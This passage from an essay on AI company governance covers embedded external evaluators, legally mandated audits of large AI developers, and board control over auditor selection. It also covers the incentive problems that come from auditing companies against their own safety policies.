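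Transluce's six weeks were due to start in early December, and Apollo's four months will probably run into 2027. It is too soon to know whether an embedded evaluator will lead a board to change a decision.

### Audits required by law

Evaluators who work inside a company by agreement can lose their access when the agreement ends. The White House accord that OpenAI cites is also voluntary. A legal duty is harder to drop, and Illinois will require audits of large AI developers from 2028, so executives at those companies will no longer be free to refuse them.

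Specialist staff may still have a lot of influence over what an auditor finds. A company whose executives choose the auditor may prefer the firm that asks the fewest questions, and a firm that wants the contract again next year has reason to ask few. American law addresses a similar problem in financial auditing by giving the audit committee of a listed company's board, rather than the chief executive, the power to hire and dismiss the auditor. An AI company's board could take the same power over safety auditors without waiting for a law.

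An auditor who only checks whether a company follows its own safety policy will pass a company that keeps weak promises and fail one that narrowly misses strict ones. This gives executives a reason to promise less. To counter that, the board would need either a minimum standard set outside the company or an auditor allowed to criticise the policy itself.

Some directors may prefer that such an auditor write a short report with a reassuring conclusion, because under Delaware's duty of oversight, a board that ignores a written warning is in a weaker legal position than one that never received it. The board would then have a record of the audit but learn little from it.
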